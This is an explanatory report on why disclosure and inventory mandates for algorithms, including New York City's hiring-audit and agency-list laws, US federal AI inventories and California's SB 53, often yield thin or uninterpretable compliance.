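# Why disclosure and inventory mandates for algorithms often produce thin compliance

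## What these mandates require and how compliance is judged

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish information or give it to an authority, without a duty to change what is disclosed. Since the late 2010s, governments have applied such mandates to algorithms, first to software used by public bodies, then to private employers' hiring tools, and more recently to the companies that build the most powerful AI models. They have often received little information. In New York City, employers who screen applicants with certain automated tools must publish a yearly audit of those tools for bias. In autumn 2023, researchers at Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, with 155 students, checked 391 employers for these audits and found 18 (*Null Compliance*, 2024).

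The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to employers who use a covered tool, and nobody outside those companies knows which of them do. Most of the difficulty in judging disclosure rules comes from missing information of this kind.

Disclosure appeals to legislators partly because they need not decide what makes a system fair or safe. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the hiring law, explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) that the law requires no specific action from an employer whose audit points to unequal results, although anti-discrimination law still applies. Similarly, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, an early draft of that state's 2025 law on frontier AI set no particular standards for developers' safety plans and required developers only to explain whether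 and how they managed catastrophic risks. Under rules like these, improvement depends on somebody reading the information and acting on it.

### Four kinds of duty

The simplest duty is to compile an inventory, a required list of the algorithms or AI uses an organisation has, with set facts about each. New York City agencies report their algorithmic tools every year under Local Law 35 (reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws). Federal agencies have a similar duty under Executive Order 13960 (Federal Register, 2020), which requires each agency to list its current and planned uses of AI, except classified or sensitive ones. Agencies must share their lists with one another within 60 days, to help them coordinate on uses they have in common, and with the public within 120 days. The order also goes beyond disclosure by requiring each agency to check its existing AI against the order's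 principles and draw up a plan to correct or retire whatever falls short.

Audits are published for the people whom the software assesses. Local Law 144, the New York hiring law, covers automated employment decision tools (AEDTs), which are software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and is used to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. According to AGORA's *NYC Local Law 144* (2021), an employer may not screen people with such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and a summary of the results is on the employer's website. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races or ethnicities, or how highly it scores them. Candidates who live in the city must also receive notice at least ten business days before the employer uses the tool on them. *Null Compliance* infers that the law is meant to help applicants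 make better-informed choices, which would give employers and vendors a reason to prefer fairer tools. The city keeps no central collection of the audits.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, contains the other two duties. It applies to frontier developers, companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places extra duties on large ones, with over $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it decides that a model's capabilities are dangerous, what it does to reduce the danger, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it protects the model from theft, among other topics. The framework covers catastrophic risks, which could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to over $1 billion of damage in a single incident.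 The legislature noted that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. It wanted timely and accurate information for both the government and the public. The developer chooses most of the content, but the statute, like the federal order, requires more than disclosure. The developer must comply with what it has written, and it may not make materially false statements about its compliance.

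The same statute requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. These are a narrow class of events that includes loss of control over a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. If the developer sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue for incident reporting for AI generally, on the grounds that many risks depend on context and may appear only after release, too late for earlier testing to catch them. Reports are valuable partly for what happens after they arrive, so *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine cases from safety-critical industries, considers near misses and learning from reports as well as the thresholds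 that trigger them. The public will see little of the California reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027, the legislature and the governor will receive a yearly summary with anonymised, aggregated information.

These differences affect how compliance should be judged. An incident report can fully serve its purpose without any citizen seeing it, but an audit fails at its main purpose if applicants can't find it, even if the employer did the calculations correctly.

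### The chain from definition to use

All four duties depend on the same steps. A rule defines what it covers, and somebody decides that a particular system or event meets the definition. Somebody then has to produce the information, publish or file it, check it, and use it. Thin compliance, meaning compliance that is missing, incomplete, or formally correct but uninformative, can arise at any step.

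Definitions can make a disclosure thin even when an agency follows the rules. The 2020 federal order excluded AI inside common commercial products such as word processors. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that runs the inventories, takes a different approach. It names twenty everyday uses, such as drafting documents and generating code, that an agency may report once no matter how many of its offices have them. A drafting tool that thousands of employees use can therefore take up one line of a correct inventory, unless the agency judges the use to be high-impact, the federal label for uses with significant effects on people.

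In most of these regimes, the regulated party has scope discretion, meaning it decides whether a system is covered. New York's rules count a hiring tool as covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, weighs that output above every other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two employers with identical software can thus have different legal duties, depending on how each describes its hiring process. Federal agencies have similar discretion over what they withhold. John Davisson, an attorney at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told FedScoop that "the public can't easily test those withholdings" as it can under freedom-of-information law. OMB tells agencies to "err on the side of inclusion" when in doubt and rejects embarrassment as a ground for keeping a use off the public list. California's legislators required the state's Department of Technology to consider,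 when recommending changes to the statute's definitions, whether outsiders could verify who falls under them.

Mistakes about which tools a mandate covers are harder to discover than later mistakes, because when an owner classes a tool as exempt, there is no document for anyone to check.

Even when an organisation accepts that a rule applies, its disclosure may not be informative. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit body of the US Congress, compared federal AI inventories with the instructions for preparing them. Twenty agencies had reported AI uses, but only five gave comprehensive information on every use. Two agencies had listed things that they later decided were not AI. Under the New York hiring law, an auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, so a valid audit may contain no figures for the smallest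 groups.

Companies also have some choice in what they publish and where. A New York employer can post its audit summary on the employment section of its website or link to another site, and applicants have to find it. A California developer may redact its safety documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the unredacted versions for five years.

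Few of the regimes include much checking. An official of New York City's Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) told a council member that agencies certify their own algorithm reports and that OTI has no mechanism to verify all of them independently, according to citymeetings.nyc's *Q&A on OTI's role in ensuring agency compliance and accuracy of reports* (2024). Enforcement of the hiring law starts when someone outside the authority complains of a possible breach. DCWP asks for the name and type of the tool in each complaint, but an applicant who never received a notice will seldom know either.

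An applicant who finds an audit and understands its ratios may still have trouble using it. They would also want to know whether a human recruiter would treat people like them any better, and no law requires employers to publish that.

### A breach, a lawful silence and an empty disclosure

An applicant could learn almost equally little from the websites of three New York employers, even if only one of them is breaking the law. The first ranks applicants with a covered tool that no auditor has examined. This breach carries a penalty of up to $500 for the first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use is a separate violation. The second uses no covered tool and lawfully posts nothing, so its website looks identical to the first employer's. The third posts an audit with every required number but no explanation that a layperson could follow, and it would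 pass as a success in any count of published audits.

*Null Compliance* takes its title from the confusion between the first two cases. Null compliance is the state in which a missing disclosure cannot be read as a breach, because the regulated party decides whether the law covers it. The paper stresses that the term describes public knowledge and not the employer's conduct, since the employer has either complied or not and the public cannot tell which. It lists seven possible explanations for a missing document, which differ considerably in law. The employer may have no tool, or may have sent the notice by email, which the rules allow. It may be in breach because it uses a covered tool without knowing about the law, uses one while waiting for an auditor, or withholds a completed audit to limit legal risk. It may have decided, rightly or wrongly, that its tool is exempt. Or the document may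 be online in a place where nobody thought to look.

A rule can remove some of this ambiguity by requiring a statement even from those with nothing to disclose. OMB requires a federal agency that uses no AI to notify it and post a public statement saying so. A covered agency whose website has neither an inventory nor a statement has therefore failed to comply, whether or not it uses AI. The statement is self-reported, but an auditor or journalist can try to disprove it. Local Law 144 has no such requirement for employers without covered tools, and SB 53 has none for developers without incidents.

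Thin compliance and illegality therefore overlap only partly. An empty audit is thin compliance even if it fully satisfies the law, and an employer that stays silent because it has nothing to disclose is not an example of thin compliance.

### The denominator problem

The same ambiguity prevents researchers from calculating compliance rates. Eighteen published audits would mean 90 percent compliance if an audit law covered 20 employers but 6 percent if it covered 300, and a researcher has no way to learn how many it covers.

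The New York study has the same problem. Its 18 audits would mean a compliance rate just under 5 percent if the law covered all 391 employers, and 100 percent if it covered only the 18 that posted. The numerator is also uncertain, because some employers comply with rules that may not apply to them. One published an audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. If six of the 18 audits in the first imaginary city came from employers outside the law, its rate would drop from 90 to 60 percent.

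Outside evidence can narrow the range somewhat. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) cites an estimate that 99 percent of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, so covered tools are unlikely to be rare. But using such a system is not the same as using a covered tool. Santoro would base a true rate on the number of hiring decisions that AI shapes, but nobody collects that number.

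Incident counts are also hard to interpret. Santoro points out that if reported AI harms double in a year, systems may be failing more often, or people may be detecting more harms, reporting more of them, or using twice as much AI. Self-driving cars are the exception, because regulators can divide crashes by miles driven.

Growth in an inventory is equally ambiguous. Federal agencies listed 3,611 AI uses for 2025, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The rise may reflect more AI, more careful listing, or both, and the total doesn't show how many uses the agencies left out. In OTI's *LL35* (2026), New York City presents a record number of disclosed tools as proof of its commitment to transparency. The record may reflect that commitment, but it could also result from the city buying more software.

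No single index measures compliance across these regimes. The available figures count different things, such as employers with a posted audit or inventory entries with every field filled in, and a regime can score high on one measure and very low on another. Each figure in the following sections is therefore given with what it counts and, where known, the total it should be measured against.

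## 2017–2026: New York City tries to list its own algorithms

New York City tried to make its own algorithms public before it turned to those used by private employers. In August 2017 James Vacca, who chaired the City Council's technology committee, introduced a bill covering algorithms that city agencies used to target services, impose penalties or police the city. It would have required the agencies to publish the source code and let the public inspect and test the systems. Nine years later the city publishes a yearly list, now with 86 tools, but no source code or test results. State auditors have found that it still has no complete inventory of its AI.

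### A disclosure bill becomes a task force

*Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson 2019) gives the fullest account of what happened to the bill. Rashida Richardson edited this "shadow report" for the AI Now Institute at New York University. The institute belonged to a coalition pressing the city for disclosure, so the report presents the advocates' side. Vacca, then in his last term, had found that he could not answer constituents who asked about the results of algorithmic systems. The police department was fighting a separate bill on its surveillance technology, and its officials suggested that complying would "help criminals and terrorists". Two weeks after Vacca introduced his bill, ProPublica and the New York Times reported that the city's medical examiner had used a faulty algorithm to examine complex DNA samples in thousands of criminal cases.

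At a hearing in October, city officials doubted that agencies could carry out the bill as written. They also feared that publication would make the city's systems less secure and help people game them. Most of the public speakers supported the bill, some with amendments.

Over the following weeks the bill shrank. One draft dropped the requirement to disclose source code and instead had the mayor publish a list of all the automated decision systems (ADS) in city agencies, meaning software that makes or helps make decisions about people. The list would have included each system's purpose and the decisions it supported. The mayor would also have had to publish a plan for releasing technical information about the systems or explain in detail the legal or other obstacles. Readers would have found either the information or a reason for its absence, which the city's later hiring law does not guarantee.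 The same draft set up a task force to advise on government use of ADS.

The 7 December 2017 version of the bill kept the task force but dropped every disclosure requirement. The Council passed it four days later, 47 to 0. Mayor Bill de Blasio neither signed nor vetoed it, and it became Local Law 49 in January 2018.

The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force (2019) reprinted the law in its final report. An ADS, in the law's terms, is any computerised implementation of an algorithm "used to make or assist in making decisions". The law covered only agencies whose heads the mayor appoints, and it gave the task force 18 months to make recommendations on six topics:

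- criteria for choosing the systems to which its other proposals would apply;
- a procedure for people to request an explanation of a decision that a system had made or assisted;
- a way for the city to determine whether a system affects people disproportionately by race, age, gender, disability or another protected status;
- a procedure for dealing with the harm when a system does so;
- a process for publishing enough about each system that the public could "meaningfully assess" how it works and how the city uses it;
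- the feasibility of archiving systems and their data.

The task force had no power to demand information from an agency, and agencies did not have to follow its recommendations. The mayor appointed the members, and he or the chair could keep them out of meetings that touched on proprietary, confidential or law-enforcement information.

By the time it reported, the task force had 17 members and three chairs, all volunteers. The chairs were city officials, led by Jeff Thamkittikasem, director of the Mayor's Office of Operations. Six of the members represented city agencies, including the police, the schools and children's services. The other eleven came from universities, civil rights and community groups, and a technology industry association. These outside members wanted to know about the agencies' automated systems, but only agency officials could decide what to share.

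### Eighteen months without a list

The task force began meeting in the summer of 2018. It first took up the definition of an automated decision system (ADS) and was still debating it the following spring. During those months, members from outside the government repeatedly asked which systems the city used.

Two task force members, Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, and Solon Barocas, who worked at Microsoft Research and Cornell, testified to the City Council on 4 April 2019 that the city had "not identified even a single system" (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). They said the city had suggested the day before that it might provide two examples, at an unspecified date.

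The city cited privacy and security as its reasons for refusing. Stoyanovich and Barocas replied that these concerns did not justify secrecy in every case. They argued that nobody could settle how much to disclose without basic details of an actual system and the specific risk of disclosing it. They also expected a report built on hypothetical examples to be too abstract for agencies to apply.

The members had meanwhile devised "ADS Cards", on which a system's developers and operators would answer specific questions about it. The idea came from academic work on standard documentation for datasets and machine-learning models. According to the testimony, the city had the task force abandon the cards at the start of 2019 "for reasons that remain unclear". The official report does not name the cards, but it records that some members favoured collecting detailed data on each system, including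 the rationale for its use, its technical features and any evaluations.

Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the Council to press the city for examples and, if that failed, to give the task force legal authority to request them. They also asked for closer supervision and, if needed, more time. The law as the task force later printed it does not grant that authority, and the task force kept to its original timetable.

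Richardson reports that the chairs told the same hearing they had no agreed definition and that the task force had not reviewed any system in use in the city. Thamkittikasem testified that the city did not plan to produce a list for the task force or the public, and would instead develop criteria for recognising an ADS. A week later AI Now published its own chart of systems in use in New York, compiled from press reports and public documents.

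The dispute continued at two public forums at New York Law School. At the first, on 30 April, members of the public asked whether the final report would include any real examples, and task force members from outside government answered that they had trouble getting information. The chairs closed the comment period half an hour early. By the second forum, on 30 May, the task force had published a checklist for deciding whether a tool was an ADS, and its members disagreed in front of the audience about the checklist's contents.

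Officials eventually let the task force examine four real systems, from the transportation, police, education and fire departments, after it worked out a protocol for legal review and obtained approvals. The task force's report names the departments but does not describe the systems.

The city's later disclosures can be used to check its reasons for holding back. The New York City Office of Technology and Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), the latest of the city's yearly lists, gives the date an agency first used each tool. By the April 2019 hearing, three agencies with seats on the task force were already using tools on the list. The police had been using facial recognition for more than seven years and the gunshot detector ShotSpotter for four. The schools had been rating teachers with a statistical growth model since 2013. Since May 2018, the children's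 services agency had been predicting which children were likely to suffer severe harm.

The city now publishes the purpose of each of these tools and at least an outline of the data each one uses, so privacy or security concerns probably never prevented anyone from naming them. Those concerns might have justified withholding code or detailed settings, but the members were asking for basic information.

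### Two reports on the same process

De Blasio released the official report on 19 November 2019, and AI Now published its shadow report on 4 December. Richardson and her contributors wrote the shadow report in anticipation of the official one, without reviewing it. Both reports describe a task force that could not agree on a definition and argued over access to examples.

According to the official report, a literal reading of Local Law 49's definition could cover an employee who adds up figures with a spreadsheet formula. Some task force members wanted to keep the broad wording because a narrower definition might exclude important tools. Others thought the broad wording would divert attention from the tools the law was meant for and make any recommendation unworkable. After considering alternatives for months without reaching consensus, the task force proposed keeping the definition and ranking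 systems by priority, using questions about factors such as a tool's complexity, its use of personal information, and how large and permanent its effects on people are.

The shadow report's definition was about as broad as the law's. To handle that breadth, it proposed that agencies keep a public archive of the systems covered by the rules and those they had excluded, such as short-lived spreadsheet formulas, with explanations. The public could then challenge an exclusion. Under the official proposal, agencies would choose their own highest-priority tools, with central guidelines and some quality checks. That would have left them considerable discretion over scope, and outsiders would have had no record of the tools agencies had passed over.

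The two reports also differ in how much they would require of agencies. Richardson and her contributors proposed that agencies answer a request to explain an automated decision within 20 days, or within five business days on critical matters such as public benefits. They suggested, as an example of a standard, that an agency stop using a system whose selection rates for protected groups differed by a set margin, unless it could publicly justify the system as necessary and show that no less discriminatory alternative existed. The official report recommends a central "Organizational Structure" that would write guidelines on these subjects later. Task force members disagreed about whether this body should have enforcement powers, and the report leaves them out. The task force acknowledged that it had sometimes chosen general recommendations over more specific ones to reach consensus.

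The city defended this caution throughout the official report. The task force was the first of its kind, and there was no industry standard for what counts as an ADS. Agencies had to obey privacy law, protect the security of city systems and respect vendors' proprietary claims. Too many new requirements at once could overwhelm agencies, so the task force preferred to phase the rules in. It also thought that very detailed advice would go out of date or imply more certainty than its members had. New Yorkers could already request records under the state's freedom of information law and challenge many decisions at hearings. The task force counted more than 400 recommendations from the public, experts and its own members, and held six community sessions besides the two forums. Richardson objects that the task force never advertised those sessions on its website, and describes a small turnout at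 the one in Queens.

The difficulty of defining an ADS justifies not having a complete list within 18 months, but it doesn't justify offering no examples for most of that time, since facial recognition qualifies under even a narrow definition. Richardson's account has a partisan source, as Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, sat on the task force and endorsed the shadow report. But Stoyanovich and Barocas's testimony supports the account's main claims, and the official report confirms that members disagreed over whether to review real systems at all.

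### From an algorithms officer to a yearly list

On the day he released the report, de Blasio signed Executive Order 50, which created an algorithms management and policy officer within the Mayor's Office of Operations. A week later Peter Koo, Vacca's successor as chair of the technology committee, introduced a bill to make agencies report their systems every year.

Agencies began to report under the executive order, and the city published a first list for 2020. In the 25 months the order was in force, the city built a reporting framework but wrote no policies on the fair and responsible use of the tools and set up no way to handle complaints, according to an audit by the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli. Agencies reported 23 tools for 2020, but the public list contained 16, according to *State comptroller* (2023), an article about the audit in the New York politics magazine City & State.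 The Department of Probation had reported some of the missing tools, but the city then told it that they did not need to be disclosed. De Blasio's successor, Eric Adams, abolished the officer's post in 2022, when he merged the city's technology offices into the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI).

Koo's bill became Local Law 35 of 2022, which made the yearly report a legal requirement. The city must compile the agencies' reports on the previous year for the mayor and the Council by 31 March. Under the text in AGORA, agencies may not disclose anything if doing so would break the law, endanger public safety or interfere with an active investigation. The yearly lists do not show how often agencies have relied on these exceptions.

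Under OTI's test, a tool belongs on the list only if it uses machine learning, predictive analytics or a similar method of data analysis, if it makes or helps make policy decisions, and if those decisions materially affect the public. The guidance gives eight hypothetical cases, four of which qualify. A chatbot that answers residents' questions qualifies. An automated application form for a benefit helps decide who receives the benefit, but it doesn't qualify because state law fixed the criteria in advance and the form does no data analysis. Software that refused people benefits by misapplying such fixed rules would therefore stay off the list.

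The published totals have risen every year under the law.

| Year of use | Tools on the list | Agencies listing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

Fifty-eight agencies took part for 2025, also a record. The health department listed 17 tools, the Mayor's Office 12, OTI 8 and the public schools 7, together just over half the total. The police listed three. Thirty-nine agencies reported having none, including the Department of Finance, the Housing Authority and the Department of Probation.

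Those zeros are useful because an auditor can test them, like the statements that federal agencies without AI must post. Agencies outside the 58 are harder to judge. In October 2024 an OTI official told the Council that the office coordinated with 45 agencies and had recently brought 24 more offices into the process, including the Council itself (citymeetings.nyc, *Local Law 35 reporting on algorithmic tools*, 2024). The 2025 table does not include the Council or four of the five borough presidents, and there is no explanation for their absence.

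Part of the growth reflects new use of software. In February 2025, for example, the children's services agency began ranking families by their risk of a future maltreatment finding, so that senior staff could decide which planning conferences needed a specialist. Wider reporting also added to the list. The city comptroller's office, which is separate from DiNapoli's, reported for the first time and listed two tools, including the Google Translate feature it had used since 2014.

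Everyday software also adds to the total. At least nine of the 86 entries are for Microsoft's Copilot assistant, Google Translate, or automatic captions and transcripts. Two offices listed Zoom's captions, though it is hard to see how these help to make decisions about policy. The schools listed a calculation that averages teachers' observation scores using weights from a union agreement, although OTI's guidance excludes a benefits form because it relies on predetermined criteria. These agencies seem to have listed tools when in doubt, while others may have read the same test more strictly.

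The rising total shows that the routine has survived three mayors and that more agencies are taking part. But the total would also rise if the city added thirty captioning tools while an agency that scores people left out its own model, so the increase does not show that agencies have become more candid.

### What an entry contains and omits

Each agency fills in an 18-item form for each tool. The items cover the tool's name, date of first use, purpose and type of computation, how much it does without staff, how often the agency uses it, whom it affects, what data it uses and what role the vendor plays. The form has no items for the tool's accuracy, bias testing, the number of people affected or the number who have complained.

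The police department's entry for facial recognition gives October 2011 as the date of first use and DataWorks as the vendor. According to the entry, the software compares an image from an investigation with arrest and parole photographs and produces a pool of possible matches, which trained investigators review. The entry describes the training data as "proprietary to the vendor" and omits how many searches the police run in a year, how often the pool contains the right person, and whether the error rate varies by race.

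OTI added the question about frequency of use to the 2025 form, along with one about autonomy, after sessions with residents in Queens libraries. The police department answered "Not specified" for all three of its tools. Its entry also puts facial recognition under "data management", a category that OTI illustrates with tasks such as removing duplicate records. The entry gives the type of computation as "matching", but OTI's guidance uses the search for a suspect from a security-camera image as an example of "ranking". Both errors are small, but anyone comparing the entry with the guidance could easily have caught them.

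Some agencies write much fuller entries on the same form. The children's services agency says that it can review about 3,000 of some 50,000 child-protection investigations a year, and that it uses a model to pick the cases in which a child is most likely to suffer severe harm within 24 months. It uses the score only to choose cases for review and does not share it with the investigators or the staff who review their work. The agency trained the model on about 815,000 past observations and tested it on about 205,000 more. A parent under investigation could learn a good deal from this entry, but it doesn't include the test results.

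Both entries comply with the form. Some of the list's thin compliance would remain even if agencies followed the rules more strictly, because the rules don't require them to report the facts that would show whether a tool works.

### The State Comptroller's two audits

Outside evidence about missing tools comes mainly from DiNapoli's office. Its first audit covered the police, the schools, children's services and the Department of Buildings from January 2019 to November 2022. The auditors found that none of the four had a formal policy for tracking the purposes and results of its AI tools, and that only children's services kept detailed records of its tools.

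They also found gaps in the public list. The schools had not reported Teach to One 360, which used AI to build personalised lesson plans. Tools in a pilot phase could go undisclosed. The Department of Buildings used no AI itself but let approved facade inspectors use it. The department did not consider itself responsible for overseeing that use, so it did not know which tools the inspectors had. Similar gaps are likely wherever contractors or licensed professionals do an agency's work, because an inventory that relies on agencies' knowledge cannot include tools they have never asked about.

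The police department cited an evaluation of its facial recognition software by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal laboratory. The auditors found no evidence that the department had reviewed the evaluation or decided what level of accuracy it would accept. If the city's form had included a question about accuracy, the department would have had to set a minimum or leave a visible blank.

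These findings are the best available evidence of what the list leaves out. City officials removed seven of the 23 tools that agencies reported for 2020, or about 30 percent, before publication. Auditors examined only four agencies, too few to estimate a citywide rate, and found one unreported tool and one area of unrecorded contractor use. The audit period ended before the city published its first list under Local Law 35, so some of the gaps may have closed since. Teach to One 360 is not among the seven tools that the schools listed for 2025, but readers cannot tell from the list whether the schools have stopped using it or still leave it out.

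City Hall replied in 2023 that much of the audit concerned the previous administration and that merging technology offices under the Office of Technology and Innovation (OTI) would allow a more centralised approach. OTI published an AI Action Plan that October. OTI's *New York City AI Action Plan Annual Progress Report* (2025) counts 37 actions in the plan, grouped into seven initiatives.

On 27 August 2026, DiNapoli's office published a follow-up to its 2023 audit, which had made three recommendations: adopt a unified framework for AI, identify gaps in policy, and adopt policies for effective governance. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, the auditors rated all three "partially implemented". As of April 2026, OTI was still developing its process for assessing the risks of AI tools. It had not completed its requirements for approving tools or its procedures for checking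 data quality and monitoring accuracy and bias. Agencies were not reporting their use of AI clearly to OTI or to the public.

City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports some progress by the city, including definitions of AI, preliminary guidance on generative AI and a citywide steering committee. The auditors repeatedly worried that so much was still voluntary. Agencies could decide whether to have a risk assessment, and the city relied on them to report their own tools. DiNapoli said that the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory of AI tools".

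An OTI spokesman responded by pointing to the record number of tools in that year's list, which does not answer the criticism. A better reply would be that Local Law 35 covers only tools that help make decisions with a material effect on the public, so even a perfect list would omit much of the city's AI. DiNapoli's finding is therefore partly about the law's limits and only partly about compliance. The reliance on self-reporting affects both.

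The city's list, despite its gaps, gives an auditor something to check, whereas the state government had no inventory of the AI systems it used. DiNapoli, whose office audited enforcement of the city's hiring law in December 2025, had examined the state's own use of AI earlier that year. *State audit warns of major gaps in oversight as AI spreads* (2025) reports uses ranging from prison surveillance to elder care, and a brief state policy that left agencies to interpret their own responsibilities. Government Technology's *New York State Needs Better AI Governance, Report Says* notes that the audit appeared just as the state's first chief AI officer was starting work.

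### An office to check the list

In November 2025 the Council unanimously passed a package of AI bills. The main bill, from council member Jennifer Gutiérrez, established an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which could do some of the checking. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) counted the package as at least the third attempt in six years to regulate the city government's use of AI.

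intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024) summarises its duties. The office is to analyse the tools that agencies use, assess risks before an agency deploys a tool, run a public platform for comments and questions about specific tools, and set up a procedure for complaints. Much of this resembles the central body that the task force had recommended in 2019, including the public portal. The New York City Council (2025) describes the office in stronger terms, as an independent body that will "audit, monitor, and regulate" agencies' AI tools and investigate complaints, and says that Local Law 35 will move into it.

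If the office works as the Council describes, someone with the authority to question the yearly list would read it for the first time. Residents could complain to the office about unlisted tools, and pre-deployment assessments could produce the accuracy and bias results that the form doesn't cover. Both depend on the office learning that a tool exists. An agency that has wrongly classed a tool as exempt may not think to submit it for assessment either, and residents can complain only about tools they have noticed.

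The office was due by June 2026, and setting it up fell to a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani. In *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?*, McDonough (2026) describes him as personally avoiding AI while facing calls both to expand the city's use of it and to restrain it. City Hall told City & State in July that work on the office was moving ahead and that the budget provided for six posts. By the end of August it had announced nothing further, neither an opening date nor any work under way. The six staff would have to assess 86 declared tools, search 58 agencies for undeclared ones, and answer the public's complaints.

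## 2020–2026: Federal agencies publish inventories of their AI

New York City published its first list of algorithms for 2020, and an executive order in December that year required US federal agencies to compile similar lists. The federal lists have since grown to 3,611 entries, about forty times as many as the city's. They also carry more legal weight, because since late 2024 the label an agency gives an AI use has determined whether the agency must test it, monitor it and let people appeal against its results. Agencies therefore have a reason to care about the label, and several changed labels in the spring of 2026, around the deadline for putting those safeguards in place.

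### An order, an act and two memos

Executive Order 13960 requires a new inventory every year, in a format designed by a council of the agencies' chief information officers. It exempts classified and sensitive uses, AI inside common commercial products, research and development, AI in national security systems, the Department of Defense, and agencies wholly within the intelligence community. It also leaves out independent regulators such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An official inside each agency approves its plans for correcting or retiring AI that falls short of the order's principles. The order does not assign anyone outside an agency to check its inventory, and it creates no right that the public could enforce in court.

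U.S. Congress' *Advancing American Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) wrote the duty into law two years later. Under it, the OMB director must require every agency head to keep an inventory of current and planned uses and to share it with other agencies and the public. The act covers the independent regulators that the order had left out, but exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. It sets no penalty for an agency that fails to file and appoints no auditor. The duty runs for five years, so it will lapse around the start of 2028 unless Congress renews it.

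In March 2024, under President Biden, OMB tied the inventories to safeguards in memo M-24-10. From December 2024, according to the online law journal Just Security, agencies had to report which of their systems affected people's rights or safety, explain the risks, and adopt minimum practices for managing them. They also had to stop using any system they could not bring into compliance. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* reports that at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), software that spots suspected contraband in suitcases counted as affecting safety, and risk assessments of individuals counted as affecting rights. OMB could allow extra time, and it approved five short extensions for DHS, according to FedScoop.

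President Trump's administration replaced the memo in April 2025 but kept most of its safeguards. OMB's new memo, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025), classes AI as high-impact if an agency uses its output as a "principal basis" for a decision or action that has legal, binding or otherwise substantial consequences for people's rights or safety. It lists 15 purposes for which AI is presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, biometric identification by law enforcement, risk assessments of foreign nationals and the screening of job applicants. The memo exempts the Department of Defense and the intelligence community from the inventory and does not cover AI in national security systems or most research.

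Most of the checking under M-25-21 happens inside the agency. An official who decides that a use the memo presumes to be high-impact is not must notify the agency's chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the document only if it asks. The chief AI officer maintains the inventory and oversees the safeguards, but must also promote AI in the agency. Each high-impact use needs an independent review by someone in the same agency who did not help develop the tool. GAO provides an outside check, but it can only recommend changes.

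### The first audit

GAO's 2023 report was the first large check of the lists. It covered the fiscal year 2022 inventories of 23 civilian departments and agencies. Twenty listed about 1,200 current and planned uses in total, and three reported none. Most of the uses were planned, and only about 200 were in operation.

GAO found five complete inventories and 15 with missing or wrong data. Some entries did not give the project's stage of development, and others did not indicate whether the agency could release them publicly. GAO recommended that all 15 agencies correct their inventories. By mid-2024, several had tried and failed. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) and DHS each gave GAO a 2023 inventory that still had gaps. The Department of Transportation had prepared its latest inventory using an earlier year's instructions. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said it had updated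 its inventory but did not provide one for review.

The lists also included uses that were not AI. In a separate audit, GAO found that DHS did not verify whether the uses on its list were AI, and that one of the two cybersecurity entries was not AI.

Some of these mistakes came from the instructions, which changed from year to year. In 2023 agencies had to list every regression model, however simple, but in 2024 they did not. Agencies were also unsure how much of their research to include. An error rate from these years therefore reflects both careless reporting and confusion about the rules.

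### How fast the lists grew

The published totals don't form a clean series, because different people counted them in different ways.

| Inventory | AI uses | Agencies | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 1,200 | 20 of the 23 audited | GAO |
| 2023 | about 700 | not given | FedScoop |
| 2024, the figure usually cited | 1,757 | not given | Government Executive |
| 2024, final total | 2,133 | 41 | FedScoop |
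| 2025 | 3,611 | 56 | Government Executive |

The drop between 2022 and 2023 probably reflects different counting methods, since few agencies were abandoning AI at the time. Sources give two totals for the 2024 inventory. Government Executive compared the 2025 list with a 2024 total of 1,757 and reported growth of 105 percent. FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way* reports that the 2024 inventory ultimately reached 2,133 uses, which would make the growth 69 percent. The smaller total is probably an early count, taken before all agencies had filed.

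Late filing also helps explain why sources disagree about how many agencies reported. OMB compiles the government-wide list from the inventories that agencies post on their own websites. The 2025 inventories were due on 28 January 2026, but the Small Business Administration posted its inventory in March, and the General Services Administration (GSA) was also late. Government Executive took its figure of 56 agencies from a version of the list that OMB had last updated on 14 April. GAO's figure of 23 covers only large civilian agencies.

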